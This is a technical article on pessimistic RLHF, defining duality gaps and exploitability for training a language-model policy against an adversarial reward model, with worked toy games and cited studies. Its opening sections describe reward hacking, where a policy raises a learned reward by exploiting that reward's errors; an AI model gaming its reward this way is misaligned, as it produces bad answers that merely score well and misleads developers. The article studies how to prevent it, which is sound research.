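# Estimating duality gaps and exploitability in reward–policy minimax training

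## The game between a policy and an adversarial reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers usually fit a reward model, a function that gives every answer a score, to those judgements and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The judgements cover only a small part of what a language model can write. Elsewhere the scores are unreliable, and a model that maximises them can end up writing bad answers with high scores. To address this, pessimistic RLHF turns training into a game in which an adversary picks the least favourable reward function that still fits the judgements, and the language model trains against it.

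These games are harder to monitor than ordinary training. A developer who stops the run has a language model and an adversarial reward, and wants to know whether the language model is the one the game was meant to produce. A standard way to check is the duality gap, which is the sum of what each player could gain by changing its strategy while the other player's stays fixed.

### Preference data and the learned reward

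The raw material is a set $D$ of $N$ comparisons. Each consists of a prompt $x$, a response $a^+$ that an annotator preferred and a response $a^-$ that the annotator rejected. The usual statistical model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a numerical reward $r(x,a)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

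$$P_r(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards make the choice a coin flip. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting a reward model means minimising the average negative log-likelihood of the choices that annotators actually made,

$$L_D(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,a_i^+) - r(x_i,a_i^-)\big),$$

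and the minimiser is the maximum-likelihood reward, $r_{\mathrm{MLE}}$.

This loss depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the predicted choices, so no amount of comparison data can determine the absolute level of the rewards. The loss also has no term for a response that appears in no comparison, so that response's score depends entirely on how the reward model generalises.

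The language model under training is the policy $\pi$, a distribution $\pi(a \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. Standard RLHF maximises the expected learned reward minus a KL penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right],$$

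which is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves probability to responses that the reference policy rarely writes.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization, or reward hacking, occurs when a policy increases its learned reward by exploiting that reward's errors. Measuring it requires a "true" reward for comparison. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators, fits a 7-billion-parameter reward model to its labels, and trains a policy on the smaller model. On both of the paper's datasets, the smaller model's reward kept rising while the larger model's reward rose at first and then fell.

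Optimising a policy against a learned reward without a KL penalty can severely degrade it. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise posts and had a larger model judge its summaries against human-written ones. The policy trained on the ordinary learned reward won 40.2% of comparisons with a KL penalty and 7.2% without it. Its divergence from the reference policy was 9.2 with the penalty and 192.6 without it.

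The KL penalty helps a lot, but it is crude because it measures how far the policy has moved and ignores whether the reward is uncertain there. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, point out that too small a penalty permits overoptimization and too large a one holds back learning, so developers have to tune it carefully. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) raises a stronger objection by proving that, under partial coverage of the data, a small divergence from the initial model does not provide enough pessimism to prevent reward hacking.

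*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example of overoptimization with no prompt and three possible responses, whose true rewards are $r^*(a)=1$, $r^*(b)=0.5$ and $r^*(c)=0$. The dataset holds a single comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$. The loss doesn't depend on $r(c)$, so a fitted reward may rank $c$ first, and a policy that maximizes it will then choose $c$, the worst response.

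### The confidence set and the max-min problem

The pessimistic remedy is to keep every reward function that the data cannot rule out and to judge each policy by the one under which it scores lowest. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyzes this approach for rewards that are linear in known features of the prompt and response. The set of reward parameters is an ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood estimate, narrow in directions that the comparisons cover well and wide in the others. The paper also gives a four-response problem in which the greedy policy for $r_{\mathrm{MLE}}$ falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expectation, however large the dataset. In the same problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ with high probability.

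An ellipsoid needs linear structure, which a neural reward model does not offer. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a threshold on the likelihood. In terms of the average loss, their confidence set is

$$C = \left\{\, r : L_D(r) \le L_D(r_{\mathrm{MLE}}) + \zeta/N \,\right\},$$

the reward functions that fit the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one. The slack $\zeta$ has to be large enough for the true reward to lie in $C$ with high probability, and so it grows with the richness of the class of reward functions.

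A policy's payoff needs one more ingredient. Since the data leave the absolute level of the reward open, an adversary could lower every reward by the same amount, stay inside $C$, and make all policies look equally terrible. Zhan and colleagues therefore subtract the expected reward of a fixed baseline. Liu and colleagues do the same with a baseline policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$, and add the KL penalty. The payoff is then

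$$J(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; a\sim\pi,\; b\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

For any one reward function the baseline term is a constant and does not affect which policy is best. It does affect which reward function is worst, and this is the reason for including it. The problem to solve is

$$V^* = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{r\in C}\, J(\pi, r).$$

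A maximiser is the pessimistic policy, the intended result of training, and $V^*$ is the pessimistic value.

The toy case now has the correct solution. Suppose $\beta = 0$ and the baseline always answers $a$, the preferred response in the data. A policy that also always answers $a$ has payoff 0 under every reward function. Now consider a reward function that gives $a$ the highest allowed reward and gives $b$ and $c$ the lowest. It fits the single comparison as well as any reward function can, and every other policy has a negative payoff under it. So the pessimistic policy always answers $a$, and $V^* = 0$.

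In general, pessimism gives a guarantee under partial coverage. Zhan and colleagues show that, if the true reward lies in their model class, the pessimistic policy nearly matches any target policy whose responses the data cover, with a shortfall of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. The data need not cover bad policies, which matters in practice because nobody collects comparisons for all the strange text a policy might start to produce.

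Solving the problem is another matter, and Zhan and colleagues call the max-min step computationally hard in general. They suggest moving the constraint into the objective as a penalty, which is also where Liu and colleagues start:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\,\big\{\, \eta\, J(\pi, r) + L_D(r) \,\big\}.$$

The adversary may now choose any reward function in the model class, but its objective penalises a poor fit to the data. A small $\eta$ keeps it close to $r_{\mathrm{MLE}}$, and a larger one lets it accept a worse fit in exchange for a lower payoff. The penalised problem is related to the constrained one but differs from it because a fixed $\eta$ does not fix the slack. When rewards lie between 0 and $R$, comparing the adversary's choice with $r_{\mathrm{MLE}}$ shows that its loss can exceed the minimum by at most $2\eta R$, but the actual excess depends on the policy.

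### Max-min and min-max training

Adversarial training of a policy and a reward model is not always pessimistic. In 2023, Pengyu Cheng and colleagues proposed a min-max scheme in which the inner problem trains a policy to maximise the current learned reward, and the outer problem refits the reward using high-quality reference preferences. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with their own max-min scheme. They object that the min-max policy still maximises an estimated reward, and so is still prone to overoptimization. Refitting corrects an error after some policy has exploited it, whereas a max-min policy has to do well under every plausible reward, including those under which the responses it is most likely to give are worthless.

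The order of "min" and "max" in an objective does not reliably show which kind of training it describes. Xu and colleagues write their pessimistic problem as a min-max from the start. Liu and colleagues swap the order of their objective to get a practical algorithm, after proving that the swap preserves the solution under certain conditions on the reward class. In both, the reward player minimises the policy's relative reward along with the data loss, so it searches for a reward that fits the data and scores the policy poorly. Refitting the reward only to improve accuracy does not select for low policy scores.

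### Training by alternating updates

Gradient descent–ascent is the direct method for the penalised problem. In each iteration, the policy takes a small gradient step to increase the objective and the reward model takes one to decrease it, each with respect to its own parameters. The version below adds the KL penalty to the sketch in Zhan and colleagues.

```
input:  comparisons D, reference policy π_ref, baseline policy π_base,
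        KL weight β, adversary weight η, step sizes α_π and α_r

r ← reward model fitted to D by maximum likelihood
π ← π_ref

for t = 1, ..., T:
    draw prompts x, responses a from π and b from π_base
    draw a batch B of comparisons from D

    # policy: one step up J(π, r)
    s  ← r(x,a) − r(x,b) − β log[ π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ]
    g_π ← average of  s · ∇ log π(a|x)

    # reward: one step down η J(π, r) + L_D(r)
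    g_r ← η · average of [ ∇r(x,a) − ∇r(x,b) ]  +  ∇L_B(r)

    π ← π + α_π · g_π
    r ← r − α_r · g_r

return the frozen pair (π̂, r̂) = (π, r)
```

The reward step lowers the scores of the policy's current responses, raises the scores of the baseline's responses, and improves the reward model's fit to the comparisons. The KL term does not appear in this step because it does not depend on $r$.

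Alternating schemes give one player more than a single step per round. Xu and colleagues replace the policy's gradient step with rejection sampling. Their policy draws $n$ responses from a fixed base model ($n = 64$ in most of their runs) and returns the one with the highest current reward. The reward model then takes one gradient step against this policy. They chose this scheme partly because adversarial training is unstable, since the policy must optimise a different reward model every round. They also drop the KL penalty ($\beta = 0$ in the notation above), arguing that the adversary already supplies the pessimism.

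Some pessimistic methods have no such loop. Zhang and colleagues restrict the adversary to the last layer of the reward model, where the worst case has a formula. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), Barla, Nevali and colleagues train several policies on separate parts of the data and combine them using a worst-case rule, without a reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism when selecting among $N$ sampled responses. The difficulty described next applies to methods that train both players.

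### Why the loss curves do not show convergence

In ordinary supervised training the loss has a fixed meaning, and a curve that flattens suggests that the model has stopped improving. Here each player's loss depends on the other player's current state. Write $F(\pi, r)$ for the penalised objective. Over one round, in which the players move from $(\pi, r)$ to $(\pi', r')$, it changes by

$$F(\pi', r') - F(\pi, r) = \underbrace{F(\pi', r) - F(\pi, r)}_{\text{policy's step, } \ge 0} + \underbrace{F(\pi', r') - F(\pi', r)}_{\text{adversary's step, } \le 0},$$

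with the signs holding whenever each step does its job. A flat curve can mean that both terms are zero. It can equally mean that both are large and cancel.

A game with two responses, $a$ and $c$, makes this concrete. Suppose the comparisons say only that the difference $d = r(a) - r(c)$ lies between −1 and 1. Let the policy answer $a$ with probability $p$, let the baseline choose evenly, and set $\beta = 0$. The payoff works out to

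$$J = d\,\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The worst case for a given $p$ is $-|p - \tfrac12|$, so the pessimistic policy has $p = \tfrac12$ and $V^* = 0$. Suppose training stops at $p = 1$ and $d = 0$. The payoff equals the pessimistic value of 0, and the policy's gradient is zero because changing $p$ doesn't help when the reward rates both responses the same. But if the adversary moves to $d = -1$, the payoff drops to $-\tfrac12$, the lowest worst case of any policy in this game.

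Gradient descent–ascent readily produces such states. While $d$ is positive, the policy raises $p$. Once $p$ exceeds one half, the adversary lowers $d$, and when $d$ turns negative, the policy lowers $p$ again. If both players use the same step size $\alpha$, the quantity $(p-\tfrac12)^2 + d^2$ grows by a factor of $1+\alpha^2$ each round until $p$ or $d$ hits a boundary. The payoff swings above and below zero, so a smoothed payoff curve looks nearly flat and close to $V^*$. A KL penalty towards an even-handed reference policy damps the motion, and with small enough steps the players settle, but a developer can't tell from the payoff curve alone whether a run has settled or is still circling.

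The reward model's data loss is no more informative. A low $L_D(r)$ confirms that the current reward still fits the comparisons, but every member of $C$ does, so it does not show whether this reward gives the policy its lowest payoff. A high payoff is also ambiguous, since it may reflect a good policy or a weak adversary. At the end of a run, the developer therefore has a frozen pair $(\hat\pi, \hat r)$ and a set of curves that cannot show whether $\hat\pi$ has the best worst case over the confidence set or was only doing well against $\hat r$ when training stopped.

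## Defining the duality gap and the exploitability of the policy

In the two-response game above, training stopped with a payoff equal to $V^*$ even though the policy had the lowest worst-case payoff in the game. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) notes that payoff is a poor measure in general, because infinitely many pairs can match or beat the solution's payoff without solving the game. Distance from the solution is also a poor measure, because it can shrink arbitrarily slowly when the objective is nearly flat. The duality gap avoids both problems by comparing the fixed pair with the best responses to it.

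### The definition

Take a frozen pair $(\hat\pi, \hat r)$ with $\hat r$ in $C$. Computing its gap takes two separate searches. One holds the reward at $\hat r$ and looks for the policy with the highest payoff against it, the best-response policy. The other holds the policy at $\hat\pi$ and looks through the confidence set for the reward that gives it the lowest payoff, the worst-case reward. The gap is the difference between the resulting payoffs:

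$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi, \hat r) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \hat r) - \min_{r'\in C} J(\hat\pi, r').$$

Liu and colleagues let $\pi'$ range over all policies that produce only responses the reference policy could also produce. The KL penalty is infinite for any other policy, so this restriction excludes no useful policies.

In the stopped game, no policy could earn more than 0 against the frozen reward, and the frozen policy earned $-\tfrac12$ against the worst-case reward, so the duality gap was $\tfrac12$.

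The duality gap is defined for a specific pair of policy and reward, and convergence theorems often concern a different pair from the one a developer keeps. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a form of fine-tuning as a game between a language model that imitates expert answers and a reward player that tries to tell the model's answers from the expert ones. It defines the gap for the average policy and average reward over all rounds of training. For a language model, playing the average policy means picking a saved checkpoint at random for each response. The average pair can have a small gap even when the last pair does not. *Online Learning* gives an example with payoff $(x-5)(y-5)$, where one player controls $x$, the other controls $y$, and both follow gradients with shrinking steps. The running averages approach the solution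 and their gap goes to zero, but $x$ and $y$ themselves never converge.

### What each player could gain

Adding and subtracting the frozen pair's own payoff splits the gap in two:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi, \hat r) = \underbrace{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \hat r) - J(\hat\pi, \hat r)}_{\text{policy-side gap}} + \underbrace{J(\hat\pi, \hat r) - \min_{r'\in C} J(\hat\pi, r')}_{\text{reward-side gap}}.$$

The policy-side gap is how much the policy could gain if only it changed, and the reward-side gap is how much the adversary could gain if only the reward changed. Neither gap can be negative, because $\hat\pi$ is a candidate in the maximum and $\hat r$ is a candidate in the minimum.

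A gap of zero therefore means that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, or saddle point. More generally, *Online Learning* states that if the gap is at most $\epsilon$, neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$, and conversely, if neither can gain more than $\epsilon$, the gap is at most $2\epsilon$.

The argument about the reward-side gap works only if $\hat r$ lies in $C$, which training on the penalised objective does not ensure. A developer has to check that $L_D(\hat r)$ is within the threshold, because a reward outside $C$ can produce a meaningless negative "gap".

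One could instead define the gap for the penalised objective $\eta J + L_D$, as Liu and colleagues do. This multiplies the policy-side gap by $\eta$, because the data loss of $\hat r$ appears in both payoffs and cancels. The reward-side gap changes more, because a penalty on poor fit replaces the hard limit set by $C$. Duality gaps from the two definitions are therefore not comparable, even after dividing the penalised gap by $\eta$.

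### How far the policy is from the pessimistic solution

Both parts of this split depend on $\hat r$, which a developer normally discards after training. The exploitability of the policy does not:

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\hat\pi) = V^* - \min_{r'\in C} J(\hat\pi, r').$$

Since $V^*$ is the highest worst-case payoff of any policy, exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $\hat\pi$ is a pessimistic policy. A developer would like to know the exploitability, but it depends on $V^*$, and finding the value of a game is in general as hard as finding an optimal policy, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*.

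The gap gives an upper bound on exploitability without requiring $V^*$. To see why, reverse the order of the two players and let

$$\overline V = \min_{r\in C}\,\max_{\pi} J(\pi, r).$$

This is the lowest payoff to which a single reward in $C$ can hold a policy that responds to it optimally. It is at least $V^*$. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward $r$ in $C$,

$$\min_{r'\in C} J(\pi, r') \;\le\; J(\pi, r) \;\le\; \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', r).$$

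The left-hand side does not depend on $r$, and the right-hand side does not depend on $\pi$. The inequality therefore still holds when we maximize the left side over $\pi$ and minimize the right side over $r$, which gives $V^* \le \overline V$.

Now add and subtract both values in the definition of the gap:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi, \hat r) = \underbrace{V^* - \min_{r'\in C} J(\hat\pi, r')}_{\text{exploitability of } \hat\pi} + \underbrace{\overline V - V^*}_{\text{min-max minus max-min}} + \underbrace{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \hat r) - \overline V}_{\text{excess of } \hat r}.$$

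The excess of $\hat r$ is non-negative because $\overline V$ is the lowest best-response value of any reward in $C$. With all three parts non-negative,

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\hat\pi) \le \mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi, \hat r).$$

Theoretical papers often write this split with two parts because they study games in which $\overline V = V^*$. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) does so for games between two policies that are both subject to a KL penalty. In general, $\overline V - V^*$ is a property of the game, so training cannot reduce it.

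Liu and colleagues use both splits to justify swapping min and max in their algorithm. They pair a pessimistic policy with a reward that attains $\overline V$. Exploitability and excess are then zero by construction, and their conditions on the reward class make $\overline V = V^*$, so the whole gap is zero. This makes the policy-side gap zero too, so the pessimistic policy is a best response to that reward. The KL penalty makes the best response unique, so an algorithm can find the pessimistic policy by solving for the reward first and then computing the best response to it.

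### A game with exact values

A small game lets us calculate all of these quantities. It has two responses, $a$ and $b$, with rewards $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, and the confidence set contains every $\theta$ from 0.2 to 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means the data are consistent with $a$ winning anywhere from 35% to 65% of comparisons. The reference policy gives each response probability one half, and $\beta = 0.5$. The calculation omits the uniform baseline because it would earn $\tfrac12$ under every reward in the set, so subtracting it would lower all payoffs equally and not change the gap.

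If the policy answers $a$ with probability $p$, its payoff is

$$J(p,\theta) = \tfrac12 + (2p-1)\left(\theta - \tfrac12\right) - 0.5\,\big[\ln 2 + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

where the bracket is the KL divergence from the reference policy.

Suppose training stops at $\hat\pi = (0.7, 0.3)$ and $\hat\theta = 0.6$. The expected reward is 0.540 and the KL penalty is 0.041, so

$$J(\hat\pi, \hat r) = 0.499.$$

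Against $\hat\theta = 0.6$ the best response, which has a closed form thanks to the KL penalty, answers $a$ with probability 0.599. It gives up a little reward to save more in penalty, and its payoff is 0.510. The worst-case reward is easy to find because the payoff is linear in $\theta$. The frozen policy favours $a$, so the adversary makes $a$ as bad as the data allow, at $\theta = 0.2$. The expected reward falls to 0.380 and the payoff to 0.339. Hence

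$$\mathrm{Gap} = 0.510 - 0.339 = 0.171 = \underbrace{0.011}_{\text{policy-side}} + \underbrace{0.160}_{\text{reward-side}}.$$

We can check the policy-side gap using a lemma from *Beyond Pessimism*. In KL-regularised games, the amount a player loses by not best-responding equals the penalty weight times the KL divergence of its policy from the best response. Here the divergence of $(0.7, 0.3)$ from $(0.599, 0.401)$ is 0.022, so with a penalty weight of 0.5 the gap is 0.011.

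The pessimistic value also has an exact solution. A policy's worst-case payoff is $\tfrac12 - 0.3\,|2p-1|$ minus its KL penalty, and both deductions vanish only at $p = \tfrac12$. So the pessimistic policy chooses evenly and $V^* = 0.5$. The exploitability of $\hat\pi$ is $0.5 - 0.339 = 0.161$, of which 0.120 comes from favouring $a$ and 0.041 from the KL penalty. In the reversed order, the adversary's best choice is $\theta = \tfrac12$, which leaves the policy no reason to leave the reference policy, and $\overline V$ is also 0.5. The three-part split is then

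$$0.171 = \underbrace{0.161}_{\text{exploitability}} + \underbrace{0}_{\overline V - V^*} + \underbrace{0.010}_{\text{excess of } \hat r}.$$

These figures are almost the same as those of the two-part split, but only because the frozen payoff of 0.499 happens to be close to $V^*$. For other pairs in the same game, the two splits give clearly different figures.

| Policy $p$ | Reward $\theta$ | Policy-side gap | Reward-side gap | Gap | Exploitability | Excess of reward |
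|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.011 | 0.160 | 0.171 | 0.161 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.041 | 0.120 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.246 | 0 | 0.246 | 0.161 | 0.085 |
| 0.599 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.069 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.085 | 0 | 0.085 | 0 | 0.085 |

At $p = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0.8$, the policy is the pessimistic one, but the gap is 0.085, all of it from the frozen reward's excess. A developer who kept training the policy to close the gap would make the policy worse. The two-part split is misleading here because it puts the entire gap on the policy's side. A policy-side gap shows only that some other policy would do better against $\hat r$, which is not evidence against $\hat\pi$ if $\hat r$ is a poor adversary. The opposite mistake is possible at $p = 0.599$ and $\theta = 0.6$, where the policy is a best response to the frozen reward but still has an exploitability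 of 0.069.

In this game, the computed gap can be negative when $\hat r$ lies outside $C$. Suppose the data had narrowed $\theta$ to between 0.6 and 0.8. The pessimistic policy would then be $p = 0.599$, with a worst-case payoff of 0.510. If the frozen reward were at $\theta = 0.5$, the best payoff against it would be 0.500, and the computed gap would be $0.500 - 0.510 = -0.010$.

### Choosing a better certificate

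The proof that the gap bounds exploitability uses only one fact about $\hat r$, namely that it belongs to $C$. Any other member will do, so for every $r$ in $C$,

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\hat\pi) \le \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', r) - \min_{r'\in C} J(\hat\pi, r').$$

The best-response value of the reward $r$ is an upper bound on $V^*$ whatever policy is being evaluated, so $r$ serves as a certificate. A developer could use the maximum-likelihood reward, which is always in $C$, or the reward from an earlier checkpoint. The best choice is the reward with the lowest best-response value. For the policy $p = 0.7$, the certificate $\theta = 0.5$ gives a bound of 0.161, which is exact, whereas $\theta = 0.2$ gives 0.246. Since $\theta = 0.2$ is the worst-case reward for this policy, a policy's worst-case reward can be a poor certificate of how much better another policy could do.

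Following a training run this way takes less computation. A developer can keep the lowest best-response value found so far and reuse it for later checkpoints, each of which then needs only a new search for its worst-case reward. Using one certificate throughout also makes checkpoints comparable, because the difference between two bounds is exactly the difference in exploitability. If each checkpoint's gap uses its own adversary, the gap can change even when the policy does not. In the table, moving the reward from $\theta = 0.2$ to $\theta = 0.5$ lowers the gap from 0.246 to 0.161 while the policy stays at $p = 0.7$. These guarantees assume exact best responses and may not hold if the searches have errors.

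### NashConv and the other meanings of exploitability

Researchers who build game-playing programs use the same quantity under another name. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, evaluate poker policies with NashConv, which adds up what every player could gain by switching alone to a best response:

$$\mathrm{NashConv} = \sum_i \Big[\max_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)\Big].$$

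Here $\sigma$ lists all players' strategies, $\sigma_{-i}$ lists the strategies of everyone except player $i$, and $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. If the two players are the policy, with payoff $J$, and the adversary, with payoff $-J$, the two brackets are the policy-side gap and the reward-side gap, so NashConv is the duality gap.

Papers use the word "exploitability" less consistently. Lanctot and colleagues use it for NashConv, the sum of the players' gains, in two-player games, and so does *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022). *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, divides NashConv by the number of players. Timbers and colleagues do the same, as does *RSD-Poker* (2026). *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) calls each player's gain an exploitability and the sum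 of these gains the duality gap. The definition above, a single player's shortfall from the value of the game, matches the one in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023).

For the frozen pair in the worked game, a reported "exploitability" could therefore be 0.171, 0.086, 0.011 or 0.161. The halved figure, 0.086, is the most likely to mislead. Averaging over both players is reasonable in poker, where the same program often plays both seats, but pessimistic RLHF deploys only the policy, whose actual shortfall of 0.161 is well above the average. In *OpenSpiel*, NashConv is the full gap, so a developer can use it directly as an upper bound on the policy's shortfall, but has to double the exploitability figure first.

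A developer could also skip the frozen reward and report only the policy's worst-case payoff. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, compute a similar one-sided measure for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator tries to tell them from real data. Their "minimax loss" is the generator's loss against the discriminator that is worst for it. If the generator reproduces the real data perfectly, the best discriminator can only guess, and the loss is $-\ln 2$. Pessimistic RLHF has no such fixed reference value, because $V^*$ depends on the preference data. Worst-case payoffs are enough to rank checkpoints, but judging how much the policy could still improve also requires an upper bound on $V^*$, which the best-response search supplies.

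## Why the gap can stay above zero at the pessimistic policy

A pessimistic policy's positive gap comes from the difference $\overline V - V^*$, the excess of the frozen reward, or both. The difference depends on the shape of the confidence set, and the excess can arise if training stops while the players are still cycling around the solution.

### When the order of min and max matters

Liu and colleagues give a condition under which $\overline V = V^*$. The reward class has to be compact, which ensures that a worst-case reward exists, and the objective has to be "convex-like" on it. They state the condition for the penalised objective, but it works the same way for $J$ over the confidence set. For any two rewards $r_1, r_2$ in $C$ and any weight $w$ between 0 and 1, there must be a reward $r_3$ in $C$ such that

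$$J(\pi, r_3) \le w\,J(\pi, r_1) + (1-w)\,J(\pi, r_2) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

In other words, for any random choice between two rewards, there must be a single reward that serves the adversary at least as well against every policy.

A convex reward class, such as rewards that are linear in known features, meets the condition because the weighted average of $r_1$ and $r_2$ is in the class and can serve as $r_3$. The confidence set is then convex too, because the data loss is convex in the reward, so an average of two rewards that fit well also fits well. The policy side needs no extra assumption, since a mixture of two policies is also a policy and the KL penalty makes $J$ concave in the policy. Ky Fan's 1953 minimax theorem then gives $\overline V = V^*$. This equality lets Liu and colleagues solve for the reward first and then take the best response to it.

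Neural reward models of a fixed size generally do not form a convex class, because one network usually cannot exactly reproduce the average of two networks' scores. This is easiest to see in an ensemble, a finite set of reward models trained on the same task.

The earlier game has responses $a$ and $b$, rewards $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.5$. If the confidence set contains only $\theta = 0.2$ and $\theta = 0.8$, without the values between them, an even mixture of the two rewards gives every policy an expected reward of one half, but neither reward can serve as $r_3$ on its own. This is because $\theta = 0.8$ gives more than one half to policies that favour $a$, and $\theta = 0.2$ does the same for policies that favour $b$.

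The max-min value does not change. In the original game the worst case was always at one end of the interval, and both ends are still available, so the pessimistic policy still chooses evenly and $V^* = 0.5$. The min-max value does change. If the adversary has to commit to $\theta = 0.8$, the best-response policy answers $a$ with probability 0.769 and earns

$$0.5\,\ln\frac{e^{0.8/0.5} + e^{0.2/0.5}}{2} = 0.585.$$

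By symmetry, $\theta = 0.2$ allows the same payoff, so $\overline V = 0.585$. The gap is therefore at least 0.085 for every pair of policy and reward in this game, including pairs with a perfect policy.

Swapping min and max is also unsafe here. A developer who did so would get the policy that answers $a$ with probability 0.769, or its mirror image. Its worst-case payoff is 0.263, so its exploitability is 0.237, while the reference policy has an exploitability of zero without any training.

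### Mixing the rewards

The difference disappears if the adversary can randomise. If it chooses $\theta = 0.8$ with probability $q$ and $\theta = 0.2$ otherwise, this is equivalent to a single reward with $\theta = 0.2 + 0.6q$, because the payoff is linear in the reward. At $q = \tfrac12$ that reward has $\theta = 0.5$, no policy can earn more than 0.5 against it, and the pessimistic policy has a gap of zero.

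Mixing rewards can lower the upper bound on $V^*$, but it cannot lower a policy's worst-case payoff, because an average is never below its smallest term. $V^*$ and the exploitability therefore stay the same. For the same reason, any weighted average of rewards in $C$ can serve as a certificate, even if the average is not in $C$. In practice, a developer averages the members' scores for each response and searches for the best policy against that average. Choosing the weights that give the lowest bound is a convex problem, because the bound is a maximum of functions that are linear in the weights.

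Barla and colleagues apply a worst-case rule to their ensemble, taking the lowest score for each response separately instead of averaging. In the two-member game, this rule gives both responses a reward of 0.2. The best payoff against this reward is also 0.2, well below $V^*$, so using the reward as a certificate would give the pessimistic policy a "gap" of −0.3. The rule can still be a reasonable target for cautious training, but it gives no upper bound on exploitability.

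### The policy commits first

The difference between $V^*$ and $\overline V$ comes from the order of play. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) responds to it. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes alignment as such a game, with the reward provider as leader and the language model as follower. Pessimistic RLHF reverses this order, since the developer first commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the reward that is worst for that policy.

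A Stackelberg equilibrium of the pessimistic game is a pessimistic policy together with one of its worst-case rewards. Such an equilibrium exists whenever the maximum and minimum do, whether or not $V^*$ equals $\overline V$. A Nash equilibrium also requires the policy to be a best response to that reward. A pessimistic policy need not be one, because the adversary would change its reward if the policy changed. In the two-member game, the even-handed policy forms a Stackelberg equilibrium with either reward, but there is no Nash equilibrium unless the adversary can mix.

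The follower can also have more information than this. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) studies a game in which one language model writes a response and a second, after seeing it, writes an alternative that makes an ensemble of preference models disagree as much as possible. An adversary that chose the reward after seeing each response would produce exactly the response-by-response minimum. In the two-member game, the value is 0.585 if the adversary commits before the policy, 0.5 if it chooses after seeing the policy, and 0.2 if it chooses after seeing each response.

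If the follower's response has a formula, the developer can avoid the min-max problem. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) let the adversary choose any reward with a given correlation to a known proxy reward and a fixed mean and variance under the reference policy. This set of rewards is not convex, because averaging two rewards with the same variance usually lowers the variance, but they derive each policy's worst-case payoff in closed form and maximise it directly. A neural reward model constrained by preference data has no such formula, so its developer still has to search for the worst-case reward.

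### Proximal equilibria in GANs

GANs have the same order of play, with the generator as leader and the discriminator as follower. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, prove that several standard GANs have no Nash equilibrium when the data come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation above 1 and the generator is a linear map that cannot stretch its standard normal input. Such a generator can never match the spread of the data. However, the Wasserstein GANs in their analysis do have an equilibrium when the data are narrower than the input and the generator cannot shrink the input, even though the generator still cannot match the data.

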